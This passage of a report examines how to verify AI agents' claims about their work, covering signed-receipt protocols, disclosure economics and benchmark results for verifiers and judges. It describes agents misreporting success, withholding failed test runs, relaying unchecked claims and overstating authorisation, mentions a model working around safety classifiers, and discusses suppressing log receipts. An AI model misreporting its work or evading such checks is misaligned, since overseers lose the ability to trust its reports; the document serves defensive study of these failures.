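"Proven" and "unproven" correspond roughly to supported and unsupported, but "failed" covers more than contradicted claims. A claim fails if an executor recorded the opposite result, but also if somebody altered an attached record, if none of the attached records matches the claim, or if the claim is malformed. For example, a claim that rests on `pytest || true` is malformed even if the tests passed, because that command always reports success. In Ghosh's tests, two honest claims failed because a server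 had answered with an error page.

The verdict also depends on what evidence the sender chooses to attach. An agent gets "failed" if it attaches an irrelevant record, but only "unproven" if it attaches nothing. An agent whose tests failed can therefore avoid the worse verdict by leaving the evidence out, and the receiver cannot distinguish it from an honest agent that has no evidence. Ghosh prevents this for malformed claims, which fail with or without evidence. For other claims, the remedy is for the verifier to fetch the records itself, since it could then find the failed test run that the agent left out.

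When the attached records support different verdicts, the verifier chooses the highest, on a scale from "failed" to "proven". If an agent attached nine failed test runs and one passed run of the same command, its claim would be proven, because the agent claimed only that a passing run took place.

### Why more self-report does not help

However many of its own reports an agent attaches, its claim stays unproven. Ghosh proves this by going through the rules for each type of claim. Every route to "proven" requires either a T2 result or a record that the signing service wrote from a person's authenticated answer or an observer's report. A T1 record can contribute only "unproven" or "failed". Since the verifier takes the best result, any number of T1 records gives at most

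max(unproven, unproven, …, unproven) = unproven.

The agent must also be unable to disguise a T1 record as a T2 record. The signing service sets the label according to who reported the result, and puts the label in a part of the record that the reporting party cannot fill in. If an agent writes "T2" inside its own test result, the label does not change. To insert an invented record, the agent would have to forge the service's signature or find two records with the same hash.

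The same conclusion follows from the definition of the verdicts. A mistaken agent would write "All tests pass" just as an accurate one would, so the sentence is compatible both with all the tests passing and with some failing. If the developer asked the agent to confirm the claim or provide a checklist, its answers would also be compatible with both.

The word of a usually reliable agent is some evidence for a claim, and a reader may sensibly act on it when little is at stake. But how much more probable it makes the claim depends on how often the agent is right about that sort of claim, which a reader cannot learn from the agent's own statements. Repeating a statement adds little, because a model tends to repeat its own mistakes. If a verifier raised its verdict for confident or repeated statements, a dishonest agent could also easily get a better one.

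### Verifiers with only two answers

SAURON, the verifier in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, marks a criterion "met" if verified evidence supports it and "unmet" otherwise. Its instructions to the investigator include the line "There is no abstention." If the investigator runs out of budget or cannot find a source, the criterion counts as unmet. SAURON attaches a marker for missing evidence, and the investigator is supposed to explain an undecidable criterion in a note for human reviewers. A reader of the file can therefore tell "false" from "unknown", but SAURON scores both as unmet.

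*The verification.\* Constraint Family* (Krausz, 2026), an Internet-Draft, proposes a check for an agent to make before it acts on a factual claim. The check labels the claim "supported", "refuted", "unverifiable" or "unknown", but outputs only "act" or "halt". The agent may act only if the claim is supported, the verifier's confidence reaches a published threshold, and the claim has survived an attempt to disprove it. If nobody has tried to disprove the claim, the agent halts, just as it would for a refuted one.

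Counting an unresolved claim as unmet is usually right when the verdict is a grade or a reward. Developers use these verdicts to train models, and if unresolved claims earned a reward, training would favour agents that wrote convincing reports and left little to check. The grader also usually has the full log and the final state of a controlled environment, where an honest agent's work will normally have left evidence. Krausz's default of halting is also reasonable, because it doesn't accuse the agent of anything, and delaying a payment until somebody confirms the approval is often cheaper than sending it wrongly.

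The default is unfair to an honest agent when the evidence is missing for reasons outside its control. The verifier may have run out of budget, or the harness may have lost part of the log. An agent that got Alice's approval over the phone would receive the same mark as one that made it up. This matters most if somebody later treats the marks as a measure of honesty. An audit that counted every unsupported claim as false would overstate how often agents misreport, especially for agents whose tools keep poor records. If the marks were used in training, an agent that noticed a real risk but couldn't document it would lose marks for mentioning it, and might learn to leave such risks out.

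The effect of the default also depends on the wording of the criterion. Some of SAURON's criteria describe bad behaviour, and meeting one counts against the agent. Suppose the investigator cannot settle whether an agent deleted some of the user's files. The default marks the criterion "The agent deleted the user's files" as unmet, so the agent avoids the penalty. It would also mark "The agent left the user's files intact" as unmet, so with that wording the agent would lose credit on the same evidence. A verifier with three verdicts would mark both sentences unsupported.

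### Claims passed from one agent to another

A claim can look better attested after another agent has repeated it. Suppose the coding agent in the refund repair gave the testing to a subagent, which read the test files, ran nothing and replied "All tests pass." The main agent's harness treats that reply as tool output, so it may log the reply and sign a receipt for it. The main agent can then report "All tests pass" and cite a genuine receipt, although the receipt shows only that the subagent wrote the sentence. In a scheme like Basu's, the main agent could tag the claim as direct tool output, which can earn the highest trust level.

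A verifier should treat a relayed claim as two claims, one that the first agent made the statement and one that the statement is true. A record of the message can support the first claim. The second gets the verdict that the original records justify, no matter how many agents have repeated it.

Ghosh's protocol enforces this by requiring every attached record to come from the sender's own run. If agent B repeats agent A's claim that the tests passed and attaches A's records, B's claim fails even though the records are genuine. If B attaches nothing, the claim is unproven. If B forwards A's signed message to a third agent, C, then C may examine it as part of an audit but must not act on it, because the message names B as its recipient. To act on A's evidence, C needs a message that A addressed to C. This is inconvenient for honest agents, but it keeps each piece of evidence attached to the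 agent whose work it describes.

Ghosh also suggests that the receiving software check every message before the model reads it, and mark each claim either as proven or with the words "the sender says". The model would then be less likely to treat an unproven claim as a fact.

Permissions need different treatment, because an agent may have good reason to pass one on. In Ghosh's protocol, a chain of permissions has to start with a named person who approved its exact terms. Suppose the person allowed agent A to request refunds of up to $200 on order 81, and allowed A to delegate. A can ask the signing service to give B a permission with a limit of $150. The service would refuse a limit of $500, a later expiry date or a permission without the order number. If S₀ is the set of requests the person allowed, and S₁ and S₂ are the sets allowed after one and two delegations, then

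S₂ ⊆ S₁ ⊆ S₀.

The receiver checks the whole chain again and confirms that the request falls within every set. The original permission lasts at most 24 hours, because the protocol has no way to revoke it.

There is good reason to leave this check to software. Anthropic reported that its model Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's internal monitoring also caught rare cases where Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission controls, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. If such a model told another agent what the user had authorised, the second agent would need to see the original permission to detect any exaggeration.

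### Verdicts for the refund report

The main verdicts below assume that the developer trusts the test service, the code host and the entries in the harness log, and that the test service's receipt covers the team's full set of tests. The last column gives the verdicts for a developer who does not trust the operator, and so cannot rely on the harness log, but knows that the test service and the code host are independent of the operator.

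| Claim | Verdict | Reason | If the developer distrusts the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent read all 40 files | Contradicted if the log is complete, otherwise unsupported | The harness log lists 31 opened files | Unsupported |
| 2a. The agent changed refund.py | Supported | The code host's receipt lists the file as changed | Supported |
| 2b. The agent changed no other file | Supported for the pushed change; for other changes, only if the log is complete | The receipt lists no other file but covers only what the agent pushed | Supported for the pushed change only |
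| 3a. All tests passed at 14:02 | Supported | The test service signed a receipt for the run | Supported |
| 3b. All tests pass now | Unsupported | No recorded test run covers the code after the edit at 14:10 | Unsupported |
| 4. The agent pushed the change | Supported | The code host signed a receipt for the push | Supported |
| 5. Alice approved it | Unsupported | No record shows an approval or a refusal | Unsupported |
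| 6a. The cause was a rounding error | Unsupported | No record establishes the cause | Unsupported |
| 6b. The fix is safe | Unsupported | No record contains a standard of safety | Unsupported |

The agent's third sentence, "All tests pass", is in the present tense, so it is a claim about the current code, and the verdict is "unsupported". The verifier can add that the tests passed at 14:02, but it should report that as a separate finding, because a label such as "partly true" would hide the fact that they ran on an earlier version of the code.

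Even if the operator invented the 14:10 edit in the harness log, the sentence would still be unsupported. The test service's receipt contains no hash of the code it tested, so nothing shows that the service tested the version the agent pushed.

Only the first sentence can go from contradicted to unsupported when the developer stops trusting the operator. The developer may still doubt it, since an operator who wanted to make the agent look good would be more likely to add file openings to the log than to remove them. That is a reason to think the claim improbable, but the agent could still have read all 40 files.

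Nobody can check the claim "the fix is safe" until someone defines "safe". If the team defines it as passing the refund tests on the final code, the judgement becomes an outcome claim, but it is still unsupported for the same reason as "All tests pass".

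## What does a missing record tell the verifier?

In the refund repair, the harness log has no entry for nine of the 40 files, and the developer has no record of an approval by Alice and no receipt for a test run after the edit at 14:10. In each case the event may never have happened, or it may have happened without leaving a record that reached the developer.

A missing record proves that an event did not happen if the records are complete, meaning that every event of that kind has a record, and the developer has all of them. Otherwise, it is only evidence that the event did not happen, and that evidence is weaker the more often real events go unrecorded.

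### How far a missing record lowers the probability

Suppose the developer is 90% sure that an action happened, 95% of real actions leave a record, and an action that did not happen cannot leave one. In 1,000 such cases, the action happened in 900, and 45 of those left no record. The 100 cases in which it did not happen also left no record. The action therefore happened in 45 of the 145 cases without a record, so a missing record lowers the probability that it happened from 90% to about 31%.

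If r is the share of real actions that leave a record, Bayes' rule gives

P(it happened | no record) = 0.9 × (1 − r) ÷ [0.9 × (1 − r) + 0.1]

| Share of real actions that leave a record | Probability that the action happened, given no record |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.82 |
| 80% | 0.64 |
| 95% | 0.31 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
| 100% | 0 |

The action is more likely than not to have happened if r is below 8/9, or about 89%. Only the last row justifies the verdict "contradicted". At 99%, the claim is improbable, but the verdict is still "unsupported".

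The developer needs to know r for this kind of action on this team. The missing record of Alice's approval is weak evidence that she didn't approve if colleagues often approve changes in conversation, but strong evidence if they approve everything through one tool that stores each approval.

Several missing records may also have a single cause. A log that captures 95% of file reads would miss about two of 40 on average, so nine separate misses would be very unlikely. But if a subagent read those nine files and the developer never received its log, that one failure would explain all nine missing records.

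The calculation also assumes that nobody chooses which actions leave records. An agent that ran the tests benefits from leaving a record, but one that changed a file without permission benefits from leaving none. A log that captures 95% of ordinary changes may therefore capture far fewer of the changes someone wanted to hide. This makes a missing record stronger evidence that an agent didn't run the tests than that it changed nothing else.

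### Which gaps cryptography exposes

| What happened to the record | What can expose the gap |
|---|---|
| Someone removed it from the middle of a chain | The sequence numbers and stored hashes |
| Someone removed it from the end of a chain | A recent checkpoint from an outside source |
| The log's operator showed it to some readers only | Witnesses who countersign the log |
| The log contains it but the search did not return it | A full copy of the log, a second log, or a signed statement that the results are complete |
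| Nobody ever made it | Nothing in the log |

In Toraman's format, each receipt has a sequence number, starting at zero, and the hash of the previous receipt. Suppose a chain has receipts 0 to 5 and someone removes number 3. The numbers jump from 2 to 4, and the hash stored in receipt 4 does not match receipt 2. To hide the deletion, they would need the signing key to renumber and re-sign every later receipt. The format requires verifiers to reject any chain that does not start at zero, since they could not otherwise tell whether the beginning was missing.

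If someone removes receipts 4 and 5 instead, the other four still form a valid chain. The first version of the draft wrongly stated that the format detected such removals, and the August 2026 version corrects this. To detect them, a verifier needs a checkpoint, which is a separate signed statement of the latest receipt's number and hash.

A checkpoint made at receipt 5 would show that the chain had been shortened, but the party presenting the chain can withhold it and supply an older one, made when receipt 3 was the latest, that matches the shortened chain. Toraman's checkpoints have no expiry date, and their signer chooses the time written on them. The verifier therefore needs a recent checkpoint from somebody else, such as an auditor who collects one every day. If a genuine checkpoint conflicts with the chain, the cause may be a deletion, a second version of the history or a signer's mistake.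 Toraman forbids verifiers to name a cause that the comparison has not established.

The operator of a log can also keep two versions and show the developer a record that an auditor never sees. An inclusion proof shows only that the record belongs to the version the reader received, so it does not reveal the second version. Witnesses can reveal it. As Ghosh explains, a witness countersigns a checkpoint only if it is consistent with every checkpoint the witness has seen. An honest witness would not sign both versions, so readers who require its signature cannot end up with conflicting histories.

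None of these tools helps with an action that never passed a recording point. Software assigns a sequence number when it makes a record, so an unrecorded action leaves no gap in the numbers. Suppose an agent runs a clean-up script that deletes ten files. The harness logs the command that started the script but may log none of the deletions, and the chain will still be intact.

### Checking one receipt and finding them all

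In the Sello protocol, the service that receives a call signs the receipt, and the owner finds receipts by searching a public log for the hash of the agent's token. *Notarized Agents* distinguishes between verifying a receipt and knowing that the search returned every matching one. If the log contains twenty matching receipts but returns only ten, those ten will pass every check even though the verifier is missing the rest.

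The other ten may be missing because the log's operator withheld them, because the search index does not cover the token hash, or because the owner searched the wrong log. The paper warns that Rekor, the public log Sello uses first, may not support this kind of search without extra software. A receipt may also be late, since the paper advises services to answer the agent first and submit the receipt in the background.

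An owner who needs the full set has three options, none of which the first version of Sello includes:

- The log can sign a statement that its results are exhaustive up to a given size of the log. If someone later finds an omitted receipt, the signed statement is proof against the operator.
- The owner can download the whole log and search it locally, which is expensive but doesn't rely on the operator's search.
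- Services can submit each receipt to several logs, so that one dishonest operator cannot hide it alone.

These options only help the owner find receipts that exist. If an agent avoids every service that issues receipts, the owner finds none, just as if the agent had done nothing. *Notarized Agents* calls this the suppression attack and suggests heartbeats as a partial remedy. Certain services named in the agent's token would issue a receipt every few seconds, whether or not the agent called them. Because the owner would know how many to expect, a missing heartbeat would be evidence that somebody was suppressing receipts.

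Nobody has built this extension, and the operator could block the heartbeats unless the services sent them directly to the owner. Even a full set of heartbeats would not reveal a call to another service that issues no receipts.

When a search finds nothing, the verifier should report why the evidence is missing, and Toraman requires it to keep four cases apart. Applied to the refund repair, they might look like this:

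- **Not claimed.** The agent's report contains no statement about a security scan.
- **Not provided.** The agent claims that Alice approved the change, but the developer has received no acceptable evidence of it.
- **Not applicable.** The team does not require a second approval for a change this small.
- **Indeterminate.** The developer has a test receipt, but it does not identify the version of the code tested.

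A missing approval record supports the claim "The developer received no evidence of an approval." Concluding that "Alice did not approve the change" requires complete records, because she may have approved it without the record reaching the developer.

### Claims that nothing happened

One good record can establish that an agent did something. A claim that it did not do something, such as "I changed nothing else", is harder to prove because any unseen record could refute it. Ghosh lists absence among the things that Proof-Carrying Messages cannot prove, because the sender chooses which records to disclose. An agent that had changed two files could attach the record for only one of them.

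Suppose the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent changed something besides refund.py. If the harness log would have captured 95% of such changes and contains none, the chance falls to about 0.6%. But if the agent could have made a change by a route the log doesn't cover, the lack of an entry doesn't make that possibility any less likely. To support a claim that an agent didn't do something, a verifier therefore needs a bounded domain, a complete record of what happened in it, and access to the whole record.

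The code host's list of changed files meets these conditions for the push at 14:12. The host has the team's program as it was before and after the push, so it can produce the list by comparing the two versions file by file, even if nobody recorded the individual edits. If refund.py is the only file that differs, the push changed no other file.

The list covers only that push. The agent might have pushed something else at 14:20, so the developer should ask the host for every push made with the agent's credentials during the run. A comparison also misses any change that the agent later undid. The code host has no information about the payments database or the test service's settings.

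The claim "I changed nothing else" has no defined scope, so the developer has to decide which parts of the system matter and find a complete record for each. For the database, the developer could compare copies made before and after the run. Limiting the agent's access is often easier. If the agent never had a password or any other route into the payments database, the developer doesn't need a log to show that it left the data alone.

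### When silence is bad news

In many systems, including Ghosh's, the agent decides which records to show. A reader then has to ask why the agent left a record out. Economists have studied the same question about sellers who know more than their customers.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a monopolist who sells closed boxes of apples. Buyers can tell from a box's size that it holds between zero and 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted them. The seller may label the box precisely, vaguely or not at all, but may not lie.

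If the label reads "at least six apples", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six. With seven in the box, the seller could truthfully have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, a box without a label contains no apples. If D is the set of quantities that the seller's statement allows, the buyer infers

quantity = min D

A seller who expects this reasoning can do no better than reveal the true number. This holds even for a monopolist who will never meet the buyer again, so it does not depend on competition or reputation.

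Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches a similar result for a salesman who earns a commission and has several pieces of data about a product. He can conceal any of the data but cannot misreport it. If communication costs nothing and the buyer can detect that he is withholding something, the buyer should assume that the withheld data is very unfavourable, and the salesman's best response is to disclose everything. In another version of the game, he reports the most favourable data and withholds the rest.

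The condition that the verifier can detect withheld records matters for test results. Suppose an agent shows the developer a receipt for one passed run. If the test service numbers its runs and the receipt is for run 10, the developer can ask for the other nine and treat a refusal as a sign that some of them failed. Without the number, the developer would have no reason to suspect that other runs existed.

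### Senders with nothing to show

In Grossman's example, buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why company managers often withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would affect the share price but not the company's future earnings. In his model, a manager may have no such information, and investors can't tell whether a silent manager is uninformed or hiding bad news. The reasoning about the apples then no longer holds, and managers with bad enough news stay silent.

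Suppose a test receipt records how many of 100 tests passed, and the developer considers every number equally likely. Each agent wants the developer to expect as high a number as possible, so it shows its receipt only if doing so raises the number the developer expects.

| Share of agents that hold a receipt | What the developer should expect from a silent agent |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 tests passed |
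| 90% | About 24 |
| 50% | About 41 |
| 0% | 50 |

When half the agents hold a receipt, the silent agents are those without one, whose numbers average 50, and those hiding a low number. The verifier's estimate for a silent agent therefore settles at about 41. An agent with a receipt for 60 does better by showing it, but an agent with a receipt for 30 does better by staying silent, because the verifier can't distinguish it from an agent that has no receipt.

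The share of agents that hold evidence has much the same role here as r had in the first calculation. A sceptical reader can take an agent's silence as proof of the worst only if every agent has evidence. In May 2026, no service issued Sello receipts, so a verifier could learn nothing about an agent from the lack of one.

### Lies that evidence can refute

Unlike the apple seller, who may withhold information but cannot lie, an agent can write anything in its report. In *Direct Implementation with Evidence*, Banerjee, Chen and Sun (2023) study parties who may lie about the facts but cannot forge evidence. Banerjee et al. sort false statements by who could refute them.

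In their example, a government has to decide on a building project. A construction firm and an environmental group both know that the threat to the environment is medium. The firm has evidence that rules out a low threat, and the group has no evidence that rules anything out.

- If the group claims that the threat is low, the lie is other-refutable, because the firm can disprove it.
- If the firm makes the same claim, the lie is self-refutable, because only the firm has the evidence against it.
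- If either claims that the threat is high, the lie is nonrefutable, because nobody can disprove it.

The nonrefutable lie can still fail. In the example, a high threat would have been so obvious that both parties could prove it, so the lack of proof counts against the claim. The researchers design fines that give each party a reason to present all its evidence, which makes a missing proof informative.

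All three kinds of lie could occur in the refund repair. A false "I read all 40 files" is other-refutable if the harness keeps a complete log of the files the agent opened. A false "All tests pass" is self-refutable if the only trace of a failed run is in the agent's own notes. If Alice never saw the change, the claim that she approved it may be nonrefutable, because no record can show that a conversation did not take place. But if her team's tool signs every approval, a real approval would have left a record, so a missing record counts against the agent.

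Banerjee and colleagues also adopt a condition called measurability, which Ben-Porath and Lipman proposed in 2012. It reflects a limit on any such system: no combination of questions and fines can distinguish two states of the world if each party's evidence and preferences are the same in both. An approval over the phone and no approval may leave identical records. Asking Alice can still work if she wants to tell the truth, because her preferences then depend on what happened.

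### Where an AI agent differs from a seller

These results depend on assumptions about the sender that an AI agent may not meet.

Drawing a conclusion from a missing record assumes that the sender knows the facts and has the evidence. An agent may not realise that it skipped nine files, or may have confused reading the tests with running them. It may also be unable to show a record that exists. Sello, for example, encrypts receipts for the owner, so the agent cannot read them, and the verifier can infer nothing from their absence from its report.

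An agent can easily write a false sentence, even if its records are hard to forge. Grossman suggests that if a seller could guarantee a statement at no cost and doesn't, buyers should treat the statement as if the seller had said nothing. Likewise, if an agent could have supplied a record for a sentence and didn't, a developer can treat the sentence as if the agent had said nothing.

A verifier can't assume that an agent leaves out only what would hurt it, because agents leave out most of what they do. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich examined, reports referred to about one logged action in eleven, so a reader who took every omission as bad news would condemn almost every report. Silence is more informative when the verifier has asked a direct question, because brevity alone no longer explains it. The agents that Xu and colleagues tested could usually answer such questions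 correctly, but the verifier still has only the agent's word for the answer.

**The sender anticipates a sceptical reader.** The apple seller labels the box because they expect buyers to assume the worst about an unlabelled one. A language model may write the same summary for a sceptical reader as for a trusting one. If so, scepticism protects the reader but doesn't lead the model to supply the missing evidence. Requiring the agent to attach a test receipt is more dependable than hoping it will anticipate the developer's doubts.

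**The sender can be made to pay.** The system that Banerjee and colleagues propose depends on fines. A model has no money, but the operator does, so the developer could ask the operator for a guarantee. Grossman shows how this can work when quality is too costly to verify, such as how well a car is built. The seller can offer a warranty against breakdowns, which are easy to observe, and buyers should be suspicious of anything less than full cover.

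An operator could similarly promise to pay for any wrong refunds after the repair. A refusal would be weaker evidence than in Grossman's model, where the chance of a breakdown depends only on the product's quality. Later changes by other developers could also cause wrong refunds, and an operator confident in the repair might still decline to pay for those.

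## How well do these checks catch false claims in tests?

A verifier can err by passing a false claim or by flagging a true one. To measure both errors, testers need a set of true and false claims that are already labeled. Most testers plant errors in accurate material, because identifying false claims that weren't planted takes a lot of human work.

### Planted errors in replies about tool output

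Basu tested the receipt checker on 1,800 constructed scenarios, each with a user's request, simulated tool outputs and a reply. The reply contained a planted error in 1,200 of them and was clean in the other 600. The scenarios were split equally among English, Hindi, Mandarin and Spanish, and each of six types of error appeared 200 times.

| Planted error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| A reference to a tool call that never ran | 94.2% |
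| "Nothing found" when the tool had returned results | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact, such as a sender's name | 89.1% |
| A wrong count | 87.6% |
| An inference worded as direct tool output | 82.3% |
| A web source that the agent never fetched | 78.4% |

The checker raised false alarms on 4% of the clean replies. The best competing method, a small classifier trained on features of the text, caught 68% of the errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the clean replies. Asking the model twice and flagging any differences caught 45% of the errors, with false alarms on 12% of the clean replies.

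The checker did worse on inferences because it partly relies on the model to tag them accurately, and worse on web sources because pages change or block the request. It also missed 5.8% of the invented tool calls, which is harder to explain because looking up a receipt that doesn't exist should always fail. Some of these misses may come from replies that left out the tags.

The overall figures also don't match the averages by error type. Basu reports that the checker caught 91% of errors overall, which matches the average across the four languages. But the six error types are equally common, and the detection rates for them average only 87%. A rival method that searches the text for suspicious patterns caught 35% overall, but its average by type is about 25%. The paper doesn't explain either gap, so small differences between its figures mean little.

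A 4% false alarm rate matters more when false claims are rare. In this benchmark, two-thirds of the replies contained an error, so nearly every alarm was correct. If only 50 of 1,000 replies contained an error, the checker would flag about 46 of those and raise about 38 false alarms, so almost half its alarms would be wrong.

The checker shows users a trust level for each claim, and claims at higher levels were generally correct more often. Claims at the "fully verified" level were correct 98.7% of the time, and those at the "unreliable" level 23.4%. Claims labelled "ungrounded", which had no tool evidence behind them, were correct 71.2% of the time. That figure comes from replies written for a benchmark, so it doesn't measure how often a working agent's ungrounded claims are true.

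### False messages between agents

Ghosh tested Proof-Carrying Messages, the protocol in which agents attach signed records to their claims, on 926 messages. Software produced the messages by running real test suites, fetching web pages, writing files and collecting approvals. Ghosh labelled each message true or false based on what had happened, before any verifier saw it. The 712 false messages included invented events, edited records, old messages sent again, permissions broader than a person had granted, and misleadingly spelled web addresses.

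| Messages | Total | Accepted | Flagged as unproven | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | 712 | 10 | 76 | 626 |
| Honest, with evidence | 83 | 69 | 12 | 2 |
| Honest, with the evidence removed | 60 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| True, but backed only by the agent's own report | 36 | 0 | 36 | 0 |
| True, but spelled or encoded in an unusual way | 35 | 5 | 12 | 18 |

The value of this result depends on how the receiver treats flagged messages. A careless receiver that treated "accept-unproven" as "accept" would let through 86 of the 712 false messages (12.1%). A receiver that refused every flagged message would let through only ten of them (1.4%), but would also turn away 14 of the 83 honest senders who had attached evidence.

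A flag is also poor evidence that the sender is lying. Of the 196 flagged messages, 120 were true. The exact proportion depends on the test's mix of messages, but the overlap is a general problem because true and false messages can both lack evidence. When Ghosh removed the evidence from 60 honest messages, the verifier flagged all of them and rejected none. It also flagged, but did not reject, many invented claims that had no evidence attached.

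All ten accepted messages relied on stale evidence, five on a passed test run and five on a file that the sender had since overwritten. A receiver who knows when the code last changed can refuse older evidence. Ghosh has also designed, but not tested, a version in which the sender must include every later record from its run, so that it could not leave out a later failure.

Before the first run, Ghosh wrote four predictions in a planning note, and two of them failed. Ghosh predicted that the verifier would accept no false messages, but it accepted at least one. Ghosh also predicted that it would prove at least 99% of honest claims with outside evidence, but it proved 76 of 78 (97%). Publishing the failures makes the results more credible, although the planning note has no public timestamp.

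The 1.4% figure comes from a second round of testing. In the first, the verifier accepted 23 of 687 false messages, 13 of them because of faults other than stale evidence. Ghosh fixed those faults, added 47 messages to test the fixes and ran the test again. This is a sensible way to improve a protocol, but the final score partly measures how well the protocol handles attacks its designer had already seen. Attacks designed by someone else might expose faults that this set missed.

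Ghosh also estimated how six existing agent protocols would handle the same messages, and found that they would accept between 504 and all 712 of the false ones. Several of the protocols check only who sent a message. Two payment protocols, AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, did best. In both, an agent presents a signed record of what a person authorised. They would catch most false claims about permission but none of the 450 false claims about tests, websites and files. A receiver that combined AP2 with two of the other protocols would still accept 365 of the false messages, or 51.3%.

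Ghosh got these figures from models based on the protocols' specifications, not from running their software. The models rejected some test messages only because they lacked information that a real payment would include, and Ghosh's best estimate for AP2 is 553 accepted messages instead of 504. The protocols were also designed for other purposes. AP2 is meant to establish whether a person authorised a purchase, so its failure to catch a false claim about a test run shows a gap in what existing protocols cover, but does not show how well AP2 handles purchases.

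### Grading whole runs against people's judgements

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* tested SAURON, the verifier that fetches its own evidence from the log and the final state, on 100 real runs of an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent did personal errands, such as auditing a user's subscriptions, in a simulated environment. People had judged the runs against 2,586 criteria and marked about 30% of the criteria unmet.

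The main score is F1 for finding the unmet criteria:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the verifier's "unmet" verdicts that match the human label, and recall is the share of criteria labelled unmet that the verifier found. A verifier that marked everything unmet would score about 0.46.

A second test measured false alarms directly. The researchers made 637 pairs of runs, each with one run containing a planted fault and one clean run, covering 13 kinds of fault. The table gives both sets of results. Every verifier used GPT-5.6 Sol as its language model.

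| Verifier | What it can read besides the final response | F1 on human labels | Planted faults caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAURON | Log and final state | 0.96 | 97% | 2% |
| Gandalf | Final state | 0.92 | 52% | 43% |
| Gandalf, given the log | Log and final state | Not tested | 74% | 7% |
| Archipelago | Changes in state | 0.92 | 58% | 50% |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Log and final state | 0.52 | 78% | 42% |
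| Autorubric | Nothing | 0.65 | 51% | 68% |
| Autorubric, given the log | Log | Not tested | 84% | 13% |

Autorubric, which received only the agent's response, never scored above 0.70 with any of the eight language models the researchers tried. Access to the records was not enough either. Agent-as-a-Judge had access to both the log and the final state but scored little better than a verifier that marked everything unmet.

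The planted fault closest to a false success was a contradiction between the agent's claims and the final state. For each kind of fault, a check's score is the share it caught minus its false alarm rate. SAURON scored 0.90 on these contradictions. Even with the log, Gandalf scored −0.27 and Autorubric scored −0.94, which means Autorubric nearly always flagged the clean run and passed the faulty one. The log shows what the agent tried to do, and these judges did not reliably compare it with what had changed.

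Most of SAURON's accuracy seems to come from having the right records. On a smaller set of 860 criteria, removing the log lowered its F1 by 0.15, while switching off the checks on its evidence lowered it by 0.03. Giving the model the whole log at once raised F1 by 0.01 but tripled the cost.

Most of the criteria behind SAURON's F1 of 0.96 concern the quality of the result, for instance whether a stored savings goal is correct. An agent can fail such a criterion without making any false claim, so the score doesn't mean that SAURON catches 96% of the false sentences in agents' reports. All the runs also came from one model doing one kind of task.

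SAURON did much worse on natural errors. The researchers ran it on TRAIL, a collection of 148 logs of real agent runs containing 841 annotated errors. For each error, a verifier had to find the right place in the log and choose the right category from 21. SAURON did both for 44% of the errors in general research tasks and 10% of those in programming tasks, which was still better than the two other verifiers tested. Some of the drop occurred because the verifiers had no final state to inspect and had to name each error's category. SAURON scored 73% and 43% on location alone.

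### Judges that read the transcript

A cheaper method is to give a language model the transcript and ask whether the agent completed its task. Advani tested this on about 300 of the simulated customer-service runs from tau2-bench, a mix of false successes, true successes and failures the agent had admitted. The five models used as judges were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini.

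The score was AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect judge scores 1. The best result was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when Advani removed the agent's last message. No judge beat that score when told to use a checklist or consider the run step by step, or when given the benchmark's specification of the task, including the actions a successful agent should have taken.

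Confident language appears to have misled the judges. Advani compared how they rated false successes and admitted failures. A judge equally confident that both were failures would score about 0.5 on this comparison. The judges scored between 0.18 and 0.30 in all 25 combinations of model and prompt, so they usually rated the admitted failures as more suspicious than the false successes. An agent that failed but wrote "your refund has been processed" could therefore get a better mark than one that admitted failing.

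Advani reports a similar failure on AppWorld, where the best judge scored 0.54, but this is weak evidence because a perfect judge would also have scored about 0.5. Every run in that test had failed, so the right answer to "did the agent complete its task?" was always no.

All five models are now old, and newer ones may be harder to fool. Autorubric with GPT-5.6 Sol caught 84% of planted faults when it had the log. But it did worst on contradictions between an agent's claims and the final state, so the problem Advani found remains even with a better model.

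Judges can also be too lenient about individual claims. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used Claude Haiku 4.5 to decide whether logs of real developers' sessions supported the agent's claims, then judged 99 of the claims by hand before seeing the model's verdicts. The model called 67% of the claims supported, while the hand check found support for 36%. The two agreed on 55 claims, and in most of the other 44 the model's verdict was more favourable to the agent.

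Two readers who gave verdicts at random, but in these proportions, would still agree on about 45% of claims. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the readers covered:

kappa = (0.556 − 0.455) ÷ (1 − 0.455) ≈ 0.185

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich judged 0.185 too low to rely on, and drew no conclusions from the model's estimate that 35.3% of all claims were unsupported. If the model was similarly lenient across the whole collection, the true share is higher.

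The result comes from testing a small model on hard cases, because simple rules had already settled the easier ones. The model also belongs to the same family as most of the agents whose reports it judged, and the researchers note that models sometimes favour text from their own family.

### Detectors trained on earlier failures

Advani found that much simpler programs outperformed the judges. One counts the words and pairs of words in a run, gives more weight to the rarer ones, and uses decision trees to combine them into a score. Its AUROC was 0.83 on customer-service tasks that were not in its training data, and about the same on the runs that the judges had assessed.

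The detector does better because it learned from labelled examples which wordings had come before failures in that environment. Phrases such as "has been" and "successfully" helped it predict failures. The judges received no such examples and took the same phrases as signs of success.

The labels came partly from similar phrases, since Advani had sorted the failures by searching each agent's last message for claims of success. Even so, the detector seems to have learned more than the search terms. Removing the 30 most informative features barely changed its score, and a version trained without the last message did almost as well.

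Advani's most striking comparison is less reliable. If a reviewer looked at the most suspicious 10% of runs, the detector would find 72% of the false successes and the best judge only 13%. The published figures make it possible to work out how common false successes were in each test:

share of false successes = share flagged × precision ÷ recall

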